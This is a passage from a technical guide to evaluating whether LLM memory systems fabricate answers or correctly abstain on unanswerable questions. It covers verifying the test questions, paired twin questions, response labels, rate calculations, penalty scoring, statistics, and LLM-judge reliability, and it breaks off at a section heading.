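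The lookup is reliable only if the list matches the conversations. A language model that writes a chat from a list of facts may add facts that aren't on it, and Spencer's checking step checks only for missing facts. MEME's prompts forbid the simulated user to invent personal details and forbid the simulated assistant to assume any. But in the sample conversation that Jung and colleagues print, the user says they are watching a show called *The Quorath Codex*, while the list has them reading a book of that name. Anyone who relied on the list would call "Which show am I watching?" unanswerable, although the user gave the answer. None of the five checks in the team's audit covers added facts.

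Planning the facts therefore makes it much easier to show that an answer is absent, but someone still has to search the finished conversations. The search is narrower because the only possible answers left are those the model added or that came in with unrelated material.

### Searching the finished history

The search should cover every name the user might have used for the person or thing in the question, along with synonyms for the attribute. For the Dr. Johnson question, that means looking for "Johnson", "my other doctor" and any mention of regular appointments. The search should include the assistant's messages, since users can ask about those too. Keyword search finds names well but misses paraphrases, and embedding search finds paraphrases but tends to miss names, so it makes sense to use both.

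A capable model can then read the history and try to answer the question. Spencer gave a model the complete text, asked it all 220 generated questions, and kept the 215 it answered correctly. For an unanswerable question, the useful output is a specific answer with the passage that supports it, which a person can check in a minute or two. If the model finds nothing, that is weaker evidence, because it may have missed a passage. LongMemEval-V2's annotators had a similar problem because they wanted to find every record that contained an answer. A coding agent went through the records and marked doubtful cases as uncertain, and people resolved those cases and checked the records in the final core set.

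The only evidence for the five questions that failed Spencer's check came from other people, such as an email from a relative, and the model declined to state what those people said as fact. An evaluator needs a rule for such cases before labelling any questions. If the user's sister writes that Dr. Johnson sees the user monthly, "How often do I see Dr. Johnson?" is no longer clearly unanswerable, whether or not the sister is right, so the safest course is to drop it.

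Unrelated conversations added for length also need checking. Half of LongMemEval's padding comes from two public collections of assistant-style chats, and the rest from conversations that Wu and colleagues simulated about other attributes. They chose this mixture to minimize conflicts, but random selection cannot rule them out. Jung and colleagues filtered some of this padding before reusing it in MEME. For every fact that could appear in one of their histories, they retrieved the ten most similar conversations and had a model look for contradictions, plausible alternatives and confusingly similar names. They removed 121 of the 1,130 conversations (almost 11%) from the everyday-life set, including one that mentioned a family home when the user lived in a one-bedroom apartment.

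MEME's filter searches for text that conflicts with the planted facts. For an unanswerable question, the evaluator should also search for the fact that is supposed to be missing, by writing a few possible answers ("I see Dr. Johnson once a month") and retrieving the conversations closest to them. A search limited to the ten closest conversations could still miss the fact, so retrieving more is better.

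People should review each question alongside whatever the searches turn up, since a question about Dr. Johnson will look unanswerable to anyone who hasn't seen the one message that mentions the doctor. Ahuja and colleagues had people vet every question and reference answer in ENT-310, and a second annotator checked each question in LongMemEval-V2.

### Removing questions that general knowledge can answer

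A question may also have an answer outside the conversations. If a salesperson has never discussed Microsoft and asks where its headquarters are, a model can reply "Redmond" from its training. A strict grader would call this a fabrication because the conversation history does not support it, but the evaluator learns nothing from it about whether the model invents memories.

LongMemEval-V2's annotators often found that models could answer their questions from general knowledge, because current models know the public versions of the software behind the test websites. They tried candidate questions on four leading models without any history and kept a question only if at least two got it wrong. In a later test of seven models on the questions with ordinary answers, the best scored 14.1% without the history. An evaluator can run the same test on unanswerable questions and remove any that a model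 answers correctly from general knowledge.

Invented names prevent most of these cases. MEME's software projects use a framework called Veltrion and a database called Crysthene DB, which can't have been in any model's training data. Private facts about a fictional user also work, though a model can still guess the right answer when it is a common value.

Selecting questions because models fail on them makes a benchmark more demanding, but a fabrication rate measured on those questions would probably overstate how often the same models invent answers to ordinary ones. LongMemEval-V2's annotators, for example, rewrote some questions until the models failed, and used some of the models' wrong answers as options in multiple-choice questions. An evaluator who wants a realistic rate should remove questions that a model can answer from general knowledge and keep the rest, including easy ones.

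### Pairing each question with an answerable twin

Even in a correctly labelled set, the wording of the questions can reveal which ones are unanswerable. If every unanswerable question contains a strange assumption or an unusual name, a system can learn to decline strange questions without checking its memory. *MOSAIC* (2026), a memory benchmark that includes images and sound, acknowledges that its unanswerable questions retain such cues and limits its conclusions about abstention accordingly.

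Including some answerable questions stops a system from scoring well by declining everything. AbstentionBench does this in each of its component datasets, and *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* reports an evaluation in which 44.7% of the 8,220 prompts were unanswerable. Including answerable questions doesn't remove the cues to which questions are unanswerable, because the two groups can still differ in style.

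Pairing each unanswerable question with an answerable twin removes most of them. The twin has the same form and differs only in the detail that decides whether the history contains an answer. "How often do I see Dr. Smith?" is the twin of the Dr. Johnson question. The names in both should come from one pool. Otherwise, a system could learn that ordinary surnames, unlike invented ones, mark unanswerable questions.

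The strictest version keeps the question identical and changes the evidence. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) does this with multiple-choice questions about Arctic science. In one condition, the options include the correct answer. In the other, another wrong option replaces it, so the model should choose to abstain. The study put 194 questions to eight models three times in each condition, for a total of 9,312 responses. The wording of a question therefore cannot explain why a model abstains in one condition and answers in the other.

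A memory evaluator can do the same by replacing the conversation that contains the fact with an unrelated one of similar length. The system then has to process two versions of the history, which takes more compute, and the evaluator must check that the user didn't repeat the fact elsewhere.

When a change makes a fact uncertain, MEME asks about the fact both before and after the change, and gives credit only if both responses are correct. A system can still pass by losing the fact during the update, as Jung and colleagues found in their own results. One system kept its memory in a single file that GPT-5 maintained. When a simulated user reported a move, GPT-5 replaced 32 entries with four new ones and lost the commute along with everything else. The system then said it had no information about the commute, which matched the correct answer, "Uncertain", by accident. A third question, asked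 after the change about a fact that the move didn't affect, would reveal that the system had lost its other memories too.

### One pair from fact to expected response

Suppose the planned fact is that Ms. Orlova, the user's piano teacher, charges £40 a lesson. In the conversation, the user asks for help with a monthly budget and mentions the fee along with the rent. The answerable question is then "How much does Ms. Orlova charge for a lesson?", and the expected response is "£40".

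For the unanswerable question, the evaluator takes another surname from the same pool and asks, "How much does Ms. Petrenko charge for a lesson?" The evaluator searches the conversations for "Petrenko", other teachers and other lesson prices, and should find nothing except the message about Ms. Orlova. The evaluator then writes an explanation for the judge: "The user never mentioned Ms. Petrenko. They said that Ms. Orlova charges £40 for a piano lesson."

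The best response is a premise correction, such as "You haven't mentioned a Ms. Petrenko, but you said that Ms. Orlova charges £40." A plain "I have no record of that" is also acceptable. Any answer that gives a price for Ms. Petrenko, including £40, is a fabrication.

One cue remains, since "Petrenko" is always paired with the unanswerable question. The evaluator can remove this cue by adding a second history that swaps the two surnames and changes nothing else.

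| Question | History with Ms. Orlova | History with Ms. Petrenko |
|---|---|---|
| "How much does Ms. Orlova charge for a lesson?" | £40 | Decline or correct the premise |
| "How much does Ms. Petrenko charge for a lesson?" | Decline or correct the premise | £40 |

Each question now has an answer in exactly one of the two histories. A system that always replies "£40" gets two of the four right, as does one that always declines. To get all four right, a system has to base its reply on which teacher the user mentioned.

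## Labelling responses and computing the rates

When the history contains no Ms. Petrenko, a system may reply that she charges £40 or that it has no record of her fee, and both replies are easy to label. It may also reply that it has no record but that the fee is probably around £40, like Ms. Orlova's. The fabrication rate depends on how the evaluator labels such mixed replies, so the evaluator has to set the labelling rules before counting.

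### Seven labels

Seven labels cover nearly all responses. The examples use the history that mentions only Ms. Orlova.

| Label | Example |
|---|---|
| Correct answer | "Ms. Orlova charges £40." |
| Wrong specific answer | "Ms. Petrenko charges £40." |
| Plain abstention | "I have no record of that." |
| Premise correction | "You haven't mentioned a Ms. Petrenko. Ms. Orlova charges £40." |
| Clarifying question | "Do you mean Ms. Orlova?" |
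| Hedge with a guess | "I'm not sure, but Ms. Petrenko probably charges about £40." |
| Abstention with an unsupported claim | "I have no fee for Ms. Petrenko, who teaches you on Tuesdays." |

The evaluator first checks whether the response gives a value for the requested fact, however tentatively. If it does, the evaluator labels it an answer or a hedge, even if it also admits that the record is missing. If it gives no value, the evaluator notes whether it declines, corrects the premise or asks the user a question. The evaluator then compares every other claim about the user with the history.

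How a label counts depends on the type of question. "How much does Ms. Orlova charge?" is answerable. "Where does Ms. Orlova teach?" has a sound premise but is unanswerable if the user never said where she teaches. "How much does Ms. Petrenko charge?" has a false premise.

| Label | Answerable | Unanswerable, sound premise | Unanswerable, false premise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | Correct | Cannot occur | Cannot occur |
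| Wrong specific answer | Wrong answer | Fabrication | Fabrication |
| Plain abstention | False decline | Abstention | Abstention, but incomplete if the test requires a correction |
| Premise correction | False decline | Abstention, flagged because the correction is itself wrong | Abstention, and the best response |
| Clarifying question | False decline, unless the question is ambiguous | Abstention | Abstention |
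| Hedge with a guess | Correct or wrong, depending on the guess | Fabrication | Fabrication |
| Abstention with an unsupported claim | False decline, flagged | Abstention, flagged | Abstention, flagged |

A response to an answerable question should count as wrong only if it is wrong in substance. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that an answer can fail an exact text match because the list of accepted answers omits a valid version. "Forty pounds" is correct even if the answer key contains only "£40".

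Labelling plain abstentions and premise corrections separately lets an evaluator score the same responses under both LongMemEval's lenient standard and LongMemEval-V2's stricter one.

The hedge with a guess is the most debatable row. It makes sense to count it as a fabrication, because if hedged guesses counted as abstentions, a system could avoid every fabrication by starting each answer with "I'm not sure, but", and the user would still get a figure of £40 that the history doesn't support. An open guess arguably deserves more leniency than a confident invention, since it at least warns the user, and Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, concede that sorting responses into correct, incorrect and "I don't know" leaves no room for hedges or clarifying questions. Hedged guesses should therefore keep their own label, so that anyone who disagrees can recompute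 the rate.

The response "It took 20 minutes from your old home, but that may have changed" counts as an abstention, even though it resembles a hedge, because it doesn't present the old figure as the current one.

Two replies from earlier examples fit none of the labels: the vague hedge that the user sees Dr. Johnson "fairly regularly", and Hindsight's answer about leading five engineers. Neither is a specific invention, so neither should count toward the fabrication rate, but both should lower abstention recall because the system didn't decline to answer.

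### Abstentions that contain inventions

Many evaluators ask only whether a response abstains. Jung and Gonen (2026), in *PHANTOMBENCH*, did this at scale with more than 60,000 invented terms and names, such as "entermolecule chemistry". They asked language models what each one meant, when it originated and so on, and defined the hallucination rate as the share of the $N$ responses that did not abstain:

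$$\text{HR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\,[\,r_i \text{ is not an abstention}\,]$$

Here $r_i$ is the response to query $i$, and the bracket equals 1 when the statement inside it is true. The formula suits the benchmark because any information about something that doesn't exist is invented. But a response that declines to answer and then adds a falsehood gets full credit.

Jung and Gonen read 64 abstentions by hand. In 23 of them, the model made specific claims about related concepts. Web searches showed that 11 of those 23 contained something false or non-existent, which is 17.2% of the 64.

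The sample is small, and a 95% interval for that share runs from about 10% to 28%. The queries were about general knowledge, so the figure can't be applied to memory systems. Memory systems face a similar risk, though, because a good premise correction adds a related fact and that fact can be wrong, like the outdated session frequency in Hindsight's correction.

A flag on the abstention records both that the system declined the question and that it told the user something unsupported. Flagging takes extra work because the evaluator has to check the whole response against the history. A sample of about a hundred abstentions will show whether the problem is common enough to justify checking them all.

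Jung and Gonen also sorted abstentions into five types, two of which would be doubtful in a memory test. In one, the model breaks an unfamiliar term into parts and guesses at its meaning, which counts as a hedge with a guess under the scheme above. In the other, the model declines to give a date or place but accepts that the thing exists. The reply "I don't know what Ms. Petrenko charges" does the same and leaves the mix-up uncorrected.

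### From labels to rates

Suppose we test a system on 100 unanswerable and 200 answerable questions. In the table, "declined" covers plain abstentions, premise corrections and clarifying questions, with or without a flag. It is best to leave ambiguous questions out of the table, because a clarifying question is the right response to them.

| | Declined | Did not decline | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
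| Unanswerable | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Answerable | 10 | 190 | 200 |
| Total | 100 | 200 | 300 |

Abstention recall is the share of unanswerable questions that the system declined, and the false-decline rate is the share of answerable questions that it declined:

$$\text{recall} = \frac{90}{100} = 0.90, \qquad \text{false-decline rate} = \frac{10}{200} = 0.05$$

Abstention precision is the share of all declines that fell on unanswerable questions. F1 combines precision and recall in a kind of average that is low whenever either of them is low:

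$$\text{precision} = \frac{90}{90+10} = 0.90, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = 0.90$$

The fabrication rate is the number of fabrications on unanswerable questions divided by the number of unanswerable questions. The table alone doesn't give this rate, because the 10 responses that failed to decline may include vague hedges. If eight were fabrications and two were vague hedges, the rate would be 8%. The rate equals one minus recall only when every response that fails to decline is a fabrication, which *PHANTOMBENCH* assumes.

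Flagged abstentions can considerably increase the share of responses that contain an invented claim. If 17.2% of this system's 90 proper declines contained one, about 15 more users would have received an invented claim. The share of unanswerable questions with some invention in the response would then be about 23%, although the fabrication rate would still be 8%. An evaluator who reports only the 8% should at least say that the abstentions were not checked.

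Some papers use other names for the four cells. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) calls the 90 unanswerable questions that the system declined "true abstentions" and the 10 answerable ones it declined "false abstentions". The 10 unanswerable questions it answered are "false commitments", and the 190 answerable ones it answered are "true commitments". A true commitment can still be a wrong answer, such as a reply that Ms. Orlova charges £60, because the table shows only whether the system answered. The evaluator therefore needs a separate accuracy figure for the answerable questions. Suppose that 170 of the 190 answers were right and 20 were wrong.

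Recall should be reported with the false-decline rate, because Jung and Gonen found signs that some models do well on invented concepts by declining more questions of every kind. They compared invented concepts with common real ones. Llama 3.1 8B failed to abstain on only 7.3% of queries about invented concepts, the best result among the six models they ran on the whole benchmark. But it and the other models that abstained most on invented concepts also tended to abstain more often on real ones. These are small models from 2024 and 2025, so their rates are a poor guide to those of current models.

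The wording of a question also affects the rate. Across the same six models, the hallucination rate was 16.2% when Jung and Gonen asked whether a concept existed and 33.4% when they asked what it meant. The memory equivalents would be "Have I ever mentioned a Ms. Petrenko?" and "How much does Ms. Petrenko charge?" An evaluator who mixes the two forms could lower the overall rate by adding more of the easier questions. Reporting a separate rate for each kind of unanswerable question avoids this, if there are enough questions of each kind.

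### Precision depends on the mix of questions

Unlike recall and the false-decline rate, precision draws on both rows of the table, so it changes with the share of unanswerable questions in the test. Write $\pi$ for that share, $R$ for recall and $D$ for the false-decline rate. Then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi R}{\pi R + (1-\pi) D}.$$

The invented system had a precision of 0.90 when a third of the questions were unanswerable. Suppose it declines answerable and unanswerable questions at the same rates on a set of 2,000, of which 100 (5%) are unanswerable. It still declines 90 of those, but it also declines 95 of the 1,900 answerable ones, so precision falls to 90/185, or about 0.49.

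| Unanswerable share | Recall | False-decline rate | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33.3% (the invented test) | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 22.5% (full LoCoMo) | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| 6% (LongMemEval) | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| 5% | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.49 | 0.63 |
| 1% | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.26 |

Precision matters to users because it measures how far they can trust the reply "I have no record of that." At 0.90, the history lacks the answer nine times out of ten when the system gives this reply. At 0.49, a user who concludes that they never mentioned the fact will be wrong about half the time. To keep precision at 0.90 when 5% of questions are unanswerable, the system would have to cut its false-decline rate from 5% to about 0.5%.

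A precision or F1 figure from a test with many unanswerable questions will therefore be higher than it would be in everyday use, if users mostly ask about things they did mention. Because the real share of unanswerable questions is unknown, a single precision figure for a product would be a guess. It is more useful to publish recall and the false-decline rate, then give the precision they imply at two or three plausible shares. These estimates still assume that the test questions are about as hard as the ones users ask.

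### What the rate divides by

Published "hallucination rates" can also differ because they use different denominators. *MedMemoryBench* tests memory on simulated medical histories and reports the share of *incorrect responses* in which the system gave a confident wrong answer instead of abstaining. That share ranges from 60% to 92% across 12 memory methods.

These figures show how a system behaves when it gets an answerable question wrong, so they are not fabrication rates in the sense used above. Every question in *MedMemoryBench* is answerable because it comes only after the facts behind it have appeared in the history.

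They also don't show how many wrong answers a user would receive. The memory system Letta scores 80% on this measure and ReMem scores 60%, which makes ReMem look much safer. But Letta answered about 51% of the questions correctly and ReMem only 34%. Multiplying each system's share of incorrect responses by its share of confident ones gives

$$\text{Letta: } 0.49 \times 0.80 \approx 0.39, \qquad \text{ReMem: } 0.66 \times 0.60 \approx 0.40.$$

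The two are almost equal as a share of all questions. The products are rough, because the accuracy figures average over six question types of different sizes, and the calculation assumes that both measures come from the version of the test without added noise.

Spencer reports both denominators in *Ground Truth First*, and which system does better depends on the denominator. The most accurate memory system in the comparison combined a graph of facts with a written summary. It made 132 errors in 972 answers, and 124 of those errors (93.9%) were confident wrong specifics. A simpler system that retrieved entries by embedding similarity made 263 errors, 165 of them (62.7%) confident wrong specifics.

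| System | Share of errors that were confident wrong answers | Share of all answers that were confident and wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Spencer's most accurate system | 93.9% | 12.8% |
| Spencer's embedding system | 62.7% | 17.0% |
| Letta in *MedMemoryBench* | 80% | about 39% |
| ReMem in *MedMemoryBench* | 60% | about 40% |

Only eight of the 132 errors made by Spencer's most accurate system were abstentions, so the 93.9% shows that its failures almost never came with a warning, which is useful to a developer deciding whether to add an abstention step. The figure doesn't show that the system invents more, because the system gave fewer confident wrong answers overall (12.8% against 17.0%). That lead is less certain, because a second, stricter LLM judge put all four memory systems at about 23% to 24%.

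Dividing by errors also lets a system improve its score by getting worse. Suppose a system gives 20 wrong answers and wrongly declines 5 answerable questions, so that 80% of its errors are confident. If it then declines 20 more questions that it used to answer correctly, the figure falls to 20/45, or 44%, even though users get the same 20 wrong answers and 20 fewer correct ones.

Calculating the fabrication rate as a share of all unanswerable questions avoids this problem, as long as the false-decline rate appears beside it. Similarly, the wrong-answer rate for answerable questions is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of answerable questions, which is 20/200, or 10%, for the invented system in the two-by-two table.

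### Why models guess, and a score that discourages it

Accuracy, recall and the false-decline rate describe a system, but they don't rank two systems when each is better on a different measure. A plain accuracy score ranks them, but it rewards guessing. Kalai and colleagues, from OpenAI and Georgia Tech, argue that this reward helps explain why language models hallucinate.

Their account begins with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. They compare generating a valid statement with the easier task of judging whether a given statement is valid, and prove that, under certain conditions,

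$$\text{error rate when generating} \;\gtrsim\; 2 \times \text{error rate when judging}.$$

A model can learn to judge spelling well because spelling follows patterns. Birthdays follow no pattern, so knowing a thousand of them doesn't help a model with the next one. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, the result implies that a model will get at least about 20% of birthday facts wrong right after pretraining, even if the text contains no errors.

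Later training removes many of these errors, but developers usually compare models by accuracy, which scores "I don't know" as zero, the same as a wrong answer. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, reviewed ten influential benchmarks and found that only one could give any credit for admitting ignorance.

The argument about pretraining has limited bearing on memory systems, which look up a user's facts in a store, but the argument about scoring applies directly. Kalai and colleagues (2025) note that searching for information doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because the scoring still rewards guessing whenever the search fails.

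The remedy is to charge for errors. Let a correct answer score 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer $-L$. If the system's answer has probability $p$ of being right, answering earns on average

$$p - (1-p)L,$$

and declining earns 0. Answering therefore pays only when

$$p > \frac{L}{1+L}.$$

To put the break-even point at a chosen confidence $t$, set $t = L/(1+L)$ and solve for the penalty:

$$L = \frac{t}{1-t}.$$

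The penalty is 1 at a threshold of 0.5, 3 at 0.75, and 9 at 0.9. The 2025 paper mistakenly prints 2 for the threshold of 0.75. At a threshold of 0 there is no penalty, so the score is ordinary accuracy.

Error penalties are much older than language models. Kalai and colleagues credit the idea to C. K. Chow's 1970 paper on the trade-off between errors and rejections in recognition systems, and exams such as the SAT used to deduct marks for wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty in the question itself, so that the model has this information when it answers, and doing so in mainstream benchmarks as well as in specialist tests of hallucination.

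An evaluator can create the same incentive by giving credit $t$ for abstaining and 0 for an error. *KGHaluBench* (Robertson, Liang and colleagues, 2026) similarly gives one point out of three for abstaining on a question that asks for three facts, so a model does better to answer when it expects to get more than one fact right. Penfield's proposed credit of 0.10 for "I don't know" is equivalent to an error penalty of only 0.11.

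The penalty reverses the incentive in the earlier LongMemEval example, where guessing on 150 doubtful questions scored 36 points and declining scored 30. With a threshold of 0.5, each of the 114 wrong guesses loses a point, so guessing scores $36 - 114 = -78$ and declining scores 0.

Results from two OpenAI models show how much the ranking can change. Kalai and colleagues ran both on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, without mentioning any penalty. The last three rows of the table give the models' scores under the scoring rule, in points per 100 questions.

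| | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini | Always declines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 20.6% | 16.0% | 0% |
| Wrong | 76.8% | 20.8% | 0% |
| No answer | 2.6% | 63.2% | 100% |
| Score with no penalty | 20.6 | 16.0 | 0 |
| Score at $t = 0.5$ | −56.2 | −4.8 | 0 |
| Score at $t = 0.75$ | −209.8 | −46.4 | 0 |

o4-mini is slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini, but it gave nearly four times as many wrong answers. GPT-5-mini scores higher at any threshold above about 8%. Both models date from 2025, and newer ones may score quite differently, but the ranking can reverse in the same way whenever a slightly more accurate system makes many more errors.

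The last column shows a weakness of the rule. A useless program that declines every question scores zero at every threshold, which beats both models once the threshold reaches 0.5. Like accuracy, the penalised score also merges different kinds of performance. With a penalty of 1, a system with 170 right answers and 30 wrong ones gets 140 points, the same as one with 140 right and none wrong. The penalised score therefore works best as a supplement to the separate rates.

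Evaluators also have to decide whether to tell the model about the penalty. When Kalai and colleagues told GPT-5-mini that errors carried no penalty, the share of questions it left unanswered fell from 63.2% to 1.5%, and its accuracy rose to 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's 20.2% under the same instruction. Because one sentence in the prompt can change a model's abstention rate this much, a published rate is hard to interpret without the prompt.

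Real users rarely state a confidence threshold, so a run without the stated penalty is closer to what they will experience. A run with the penalty tests whether the system can become more cautious on request. The right threshold depends on the use, and should be much higher for questions about medication than for film recommendations.

### How certain a rate is

A rate from a small test is only an estimate. Suppose a system declines 29 of LongMemEval's 30 unanswerable questions, for a recall of 96.7%. The simplest formula for a 95% interval gives 90% to 103%, which is impossible at the upper end. The Wilson interval avoids this and works better for rates near 0 or 1. With $\hat{p}$ for the observed rate, $n$ for the number of questions and $z = 1.96$, it is

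$$\frac{\hat{p} + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \;\pm\; z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}.$$

For 29 out of 30, this gives roughly 83% to 99%, so the system might fail to decline anywhere from one in a hundred unanswerable questions to one in six.

The invented system's recall of 90 out of 100 has an interval of about 83% to 94%, and its false-decline rate of 10 out of 200 has an interval of 2.7% to 9.0%. Precision varies widely across the second interval. If 5% of questions are unanswerable and recall is 0.90, precision is about 0.63 at a false-decline rate of 2.7% and about 0.35 at 9.0%. An evaluator who wants to estimate precision in everyday use may therefore need more answerable questions than unanswerable ones.

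A margin of plus or minus five percentage points requires about 140 questions when the true rate is near 10% or 90%, and about 385 when it is near 50%.

A score with no failures also needs an interval. If a system fabricates on none of $n$ questions, the 95% upper bound on its fabrication rate is

$$1 - 0.05^{1/n},$$

which is about 9.5% for 30 questions. Spencer applied this kind of bound to a test of whether memory systems repeat false claims planted in incoming emails. One system passed all 14 tests in each of three runs, or 42 trials in total. Spencer calculated the bound from the 14 distinct tests and got 19%, because asking the same question again gives much less information than asking a new one.

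### Comparing two systems on the same questions

Suppose System A declines 90 of 100 unanswerable questions and System B declines 82 of the same 100. A paired test, which compares their responses question by question, may detect a difference between the systems even though their intervals, 83% to 94% and 73% to 88%, overlap.

McNemar's test ignores the questions on which the systems agree. Let $b$ be the number that only A declined and $c$ the number that only B declined. If the systems were equally good, each of these $b + c$ questions would be as likely to favour one as the other, like tosses of a fair coin. The exact two-sided p-value, the probability of a split at least this uneven if the systems were equally good, is

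$$p = 2\sum_{k=0}^{\min(b,c)} \binom{b+c}{k}\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{b+c},$$

with a maximum of 1. The same totals of 90 and 82 can lead to different conclusions:

| | Only A declined | Only B declined | Both declined | Neither declined | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly the same failures | 9 | 1 | 81 | 9 | 0.02 |
| Mostly different failures | 17 | 9 | 73 | 1 | 0.17 |

In the upper row, B fails on nearly every question that A fails on and on nine others, which is fairly good evidence that A is better at declining. In the lower row, each system declines many questions that the other doesn't, so the difference of eight could easily be chance. An evaluator needs the result for each question to run the test, so it helps when developers publish those results along with the totals.

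A separate test should compare false declines on the answerable questions. If A declines more of both the answerable and the unanswerable questions, it is more cautious, and whether it is better depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. McNemar's test doesn't work for penalised scores, because they have more than two possible values. Kalai and colleagues used a paired permutation test for their penalised scores. For each question, the test randomly either swaps the two systems' scores or leaves them alone. It repeats this many thousands of times and counts how often the shuffled difference between the systems is at least as large as the real one.

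Both tests treat the questions as independent, but memory questions are often grouped by user. If extraction drops one conversation, several answers may fail together. In Spencer's short-history comparison, the most accurate system was right on 45 answers that a rival system got wrong, and the reverse happened on 23, which gives a p-value of 0.010. But when Spencer resampled whole users instead of single answers, the 95% interval for the lead ran from 0.2 to 5.5 percentage points, which only just excluded zero. For a test with 300 questions about only five or six users, the number of users may limit the conclusions more than the number of questions.

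## How far an LLM judge can be trusted to grade abstention

A confidence interval accounts for chance in which questions a test contains, but not for incorrect labels. In most evaluations of memory systems, an LLM judge assigns the labels, and its error rate can be as large as the fabrication rate being measured. If a system fabricates on 4% of unanswerable questions and the judge wrongly flags 5% of the other responses as fabrications, more than half of the reported fabrications will be false alarms.

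### What the judge reads and decides

For LongMemEval, Wu and colleagues used a version of GPT-4o from August 2024 as the judge. The judge is generally told to reply "yes" if the response contains the correct answer and "no" if it contains only part of the required information. Some question types have their own instructions, such as accepting a count of days that is off by one in questions about dates.

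*Beyond Dialogue Time* reproduces the separate prompt for grading abstention questions. The prompt gives the judge an explanation instead of a reference answer, states that the question is unanswerable, and has the judge decide whether the response recognises this. A response passes if it states that the information is incomplete, or that the user gave some related information but not the detail in question.

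One abstention question asks what the user baked for their uncle's birthday party. The expected answer is that the user never mentioned this, but did mention baking for their niece's party. A plain "I have no record of that" contains only half of this answer, so it could fail under the general prompt, but the abstention prompt accepts it.

Hindsight answered that it had no record of a cake for the uncle, but that the user had made a lemon blueberry cake for their niece. The judge passed this premise correction because it matched the explanation. But the explanation doesn't say what kind of cake the niece got, so the judge could not check the flavour. Hindsight's stored memories mention lemon and blueberry, but the judge would probably have passed "chocolate cake" too.

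The abstention prompt can't measure false declines, because it states that the question has no answer. The general prompt can't either, because a wrong answer and a false decline both get a "no". An evaluator therefore needs at least a third label for answerable questions. The grading prompt in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) has "correct", "incorrect" and "not attempted". One of its examples of a correct answer names Barack Obama's daughters and adds that the speaker isn't sure, so the judge should grade a hedged answer to an answerable question on its content.

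### Keyword matching

The alternative to a judge is a program that looks for set phrases. LoCoMo's scorer, for example, looks for "no information available" and "not mentioned". The table shows how LoCoMo's rule and LongMemEval's abstention prompt grade four replies about Ms. Petrenko, the piano teacher the user never mentioned.

| Reply | Keyword rule | Abstention prompt |
|---|---|---|
| "I have no record of that." | Fails | Passes |
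| "You haven't mentioned a Ms. Petrenko. Ms. Orlova charges £40." | Fails | Passes |
| "Her fee was not mentioned, but it is probably £40." | Passes | Unclear |
| "Ms. Petrenko charges £40." | Fails | Fails |

The keyword rule gets the first three wrong. A longer list of phrases would grade the first two replies correctly, but each added phrase could also cause a hedged guess to be counted as an abstention. The judge handles ordinary variation in wording much better, and its only doubtful case is the hedged guess, which the prompt has no rule for.

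Keyword matching is free and always gives the same result for the same text. An evaluator can run both keyword matching and an LLM judge, then read the responses where they disagree, which will include many of the hedges.

### How often judges agree with people

Wu and colleagues report that their judge agrees with human experts more than 97% of the time, averaged over seven types of question. They tested it on responses from GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B to 30 questions of each type. On abstention, the judge agreed with the experts on 29 of GPT-4o's 30 responses and 27 of Llama's, or 56 of 60 in total (93.3%, with a 95% interval of roughly 84% to 97%). On the other six types, it agreed with them on 354 of 360 responses (98.3%).

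The judge's error rate was about four times as high on abstention as on everything else, though the sample is small. An error rate of 6.7% amounts to two of LongMemEval's 30 abstention questions, so a gap of two questions between systems could come entirely from the judge. Wu and colleagues report the number of errors but not their direction, so it's unclear whether the errors make systems look better or worse. The judge, GPT-4o, is now an old model, and a current one may do better.

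*AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI agents that use tools stop when they should, for instance when a user's instructions contradict each other. The judge, GPT-5.4, reads the task and the agent's final message but no record of what the agent did. Three members of the team labelled 200 responses, and the judge disagreed with their majority on four. All four were false positives, in which the judge labelled as an abstention a response that the majority had not.

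About 64 of the 200 responses (32%) were abstentions. The judge recognised all of them and wrongly accepted about 3% of the other responses as abstentions. Three people from outside the team then labelled 80 new responses. The judge disagreed with them on two, accepting one response that they had not labelled an abstention and rejecting one that they had.

These are strong results, but Liu and colleagues had already revised the judge's instructions in three major rounds, each using a sample of 100 task pairs. An evaluator with a quickly written prompt shouldn't expect 98%. The final prompt also describes eight situations in which an agent should stop and indicates whether the current task is meant to be one of them. An agent that refuses to send money may be easier to grade than a memory system that corrects a name and adds a related fact.

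Less polished judges do worse. For *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, one person labelled 100 responses that GPT-4o-mini gave to unanswerable questions, and the judge, also GPT-4o-mini, agreed with the person on 84. In 10 of the 16 disagreements, the judge labelled the response an abstention and the person didn't. The paper calls this bias conservative and acceptable because it doesn't favour any particular model. But the sample contained only one model's responses, so it can't show that the bias is equal across models. The bias also makes a model's fabrication rate look lower than it is.

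*STALE* (2026) found the opposite tendency in a test of whether models notice that a stored memory is out of date. People labelled 240 responses, marking 133 wrong and 107 correct. The judge accepted 2 of the wrong responses (1.50%) and rejected 8 of the correct ones (7.48%). A judge like this would make a system look worse than it is. Since judges can err in either direction, an evaluator has to measure which way the chosen judge errs with the prompt in use.

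In *EARS* (2026), judges had to identify the reason for an abstention, such as an ambiguous query or a missing capability. The best judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, matched the human label on 87.6% of 602 examples. A judge that has to choose among seven labels will probably make more mistakes than one that only classifies whether a response abstains.

### Kappa, and why high agreement can mean little

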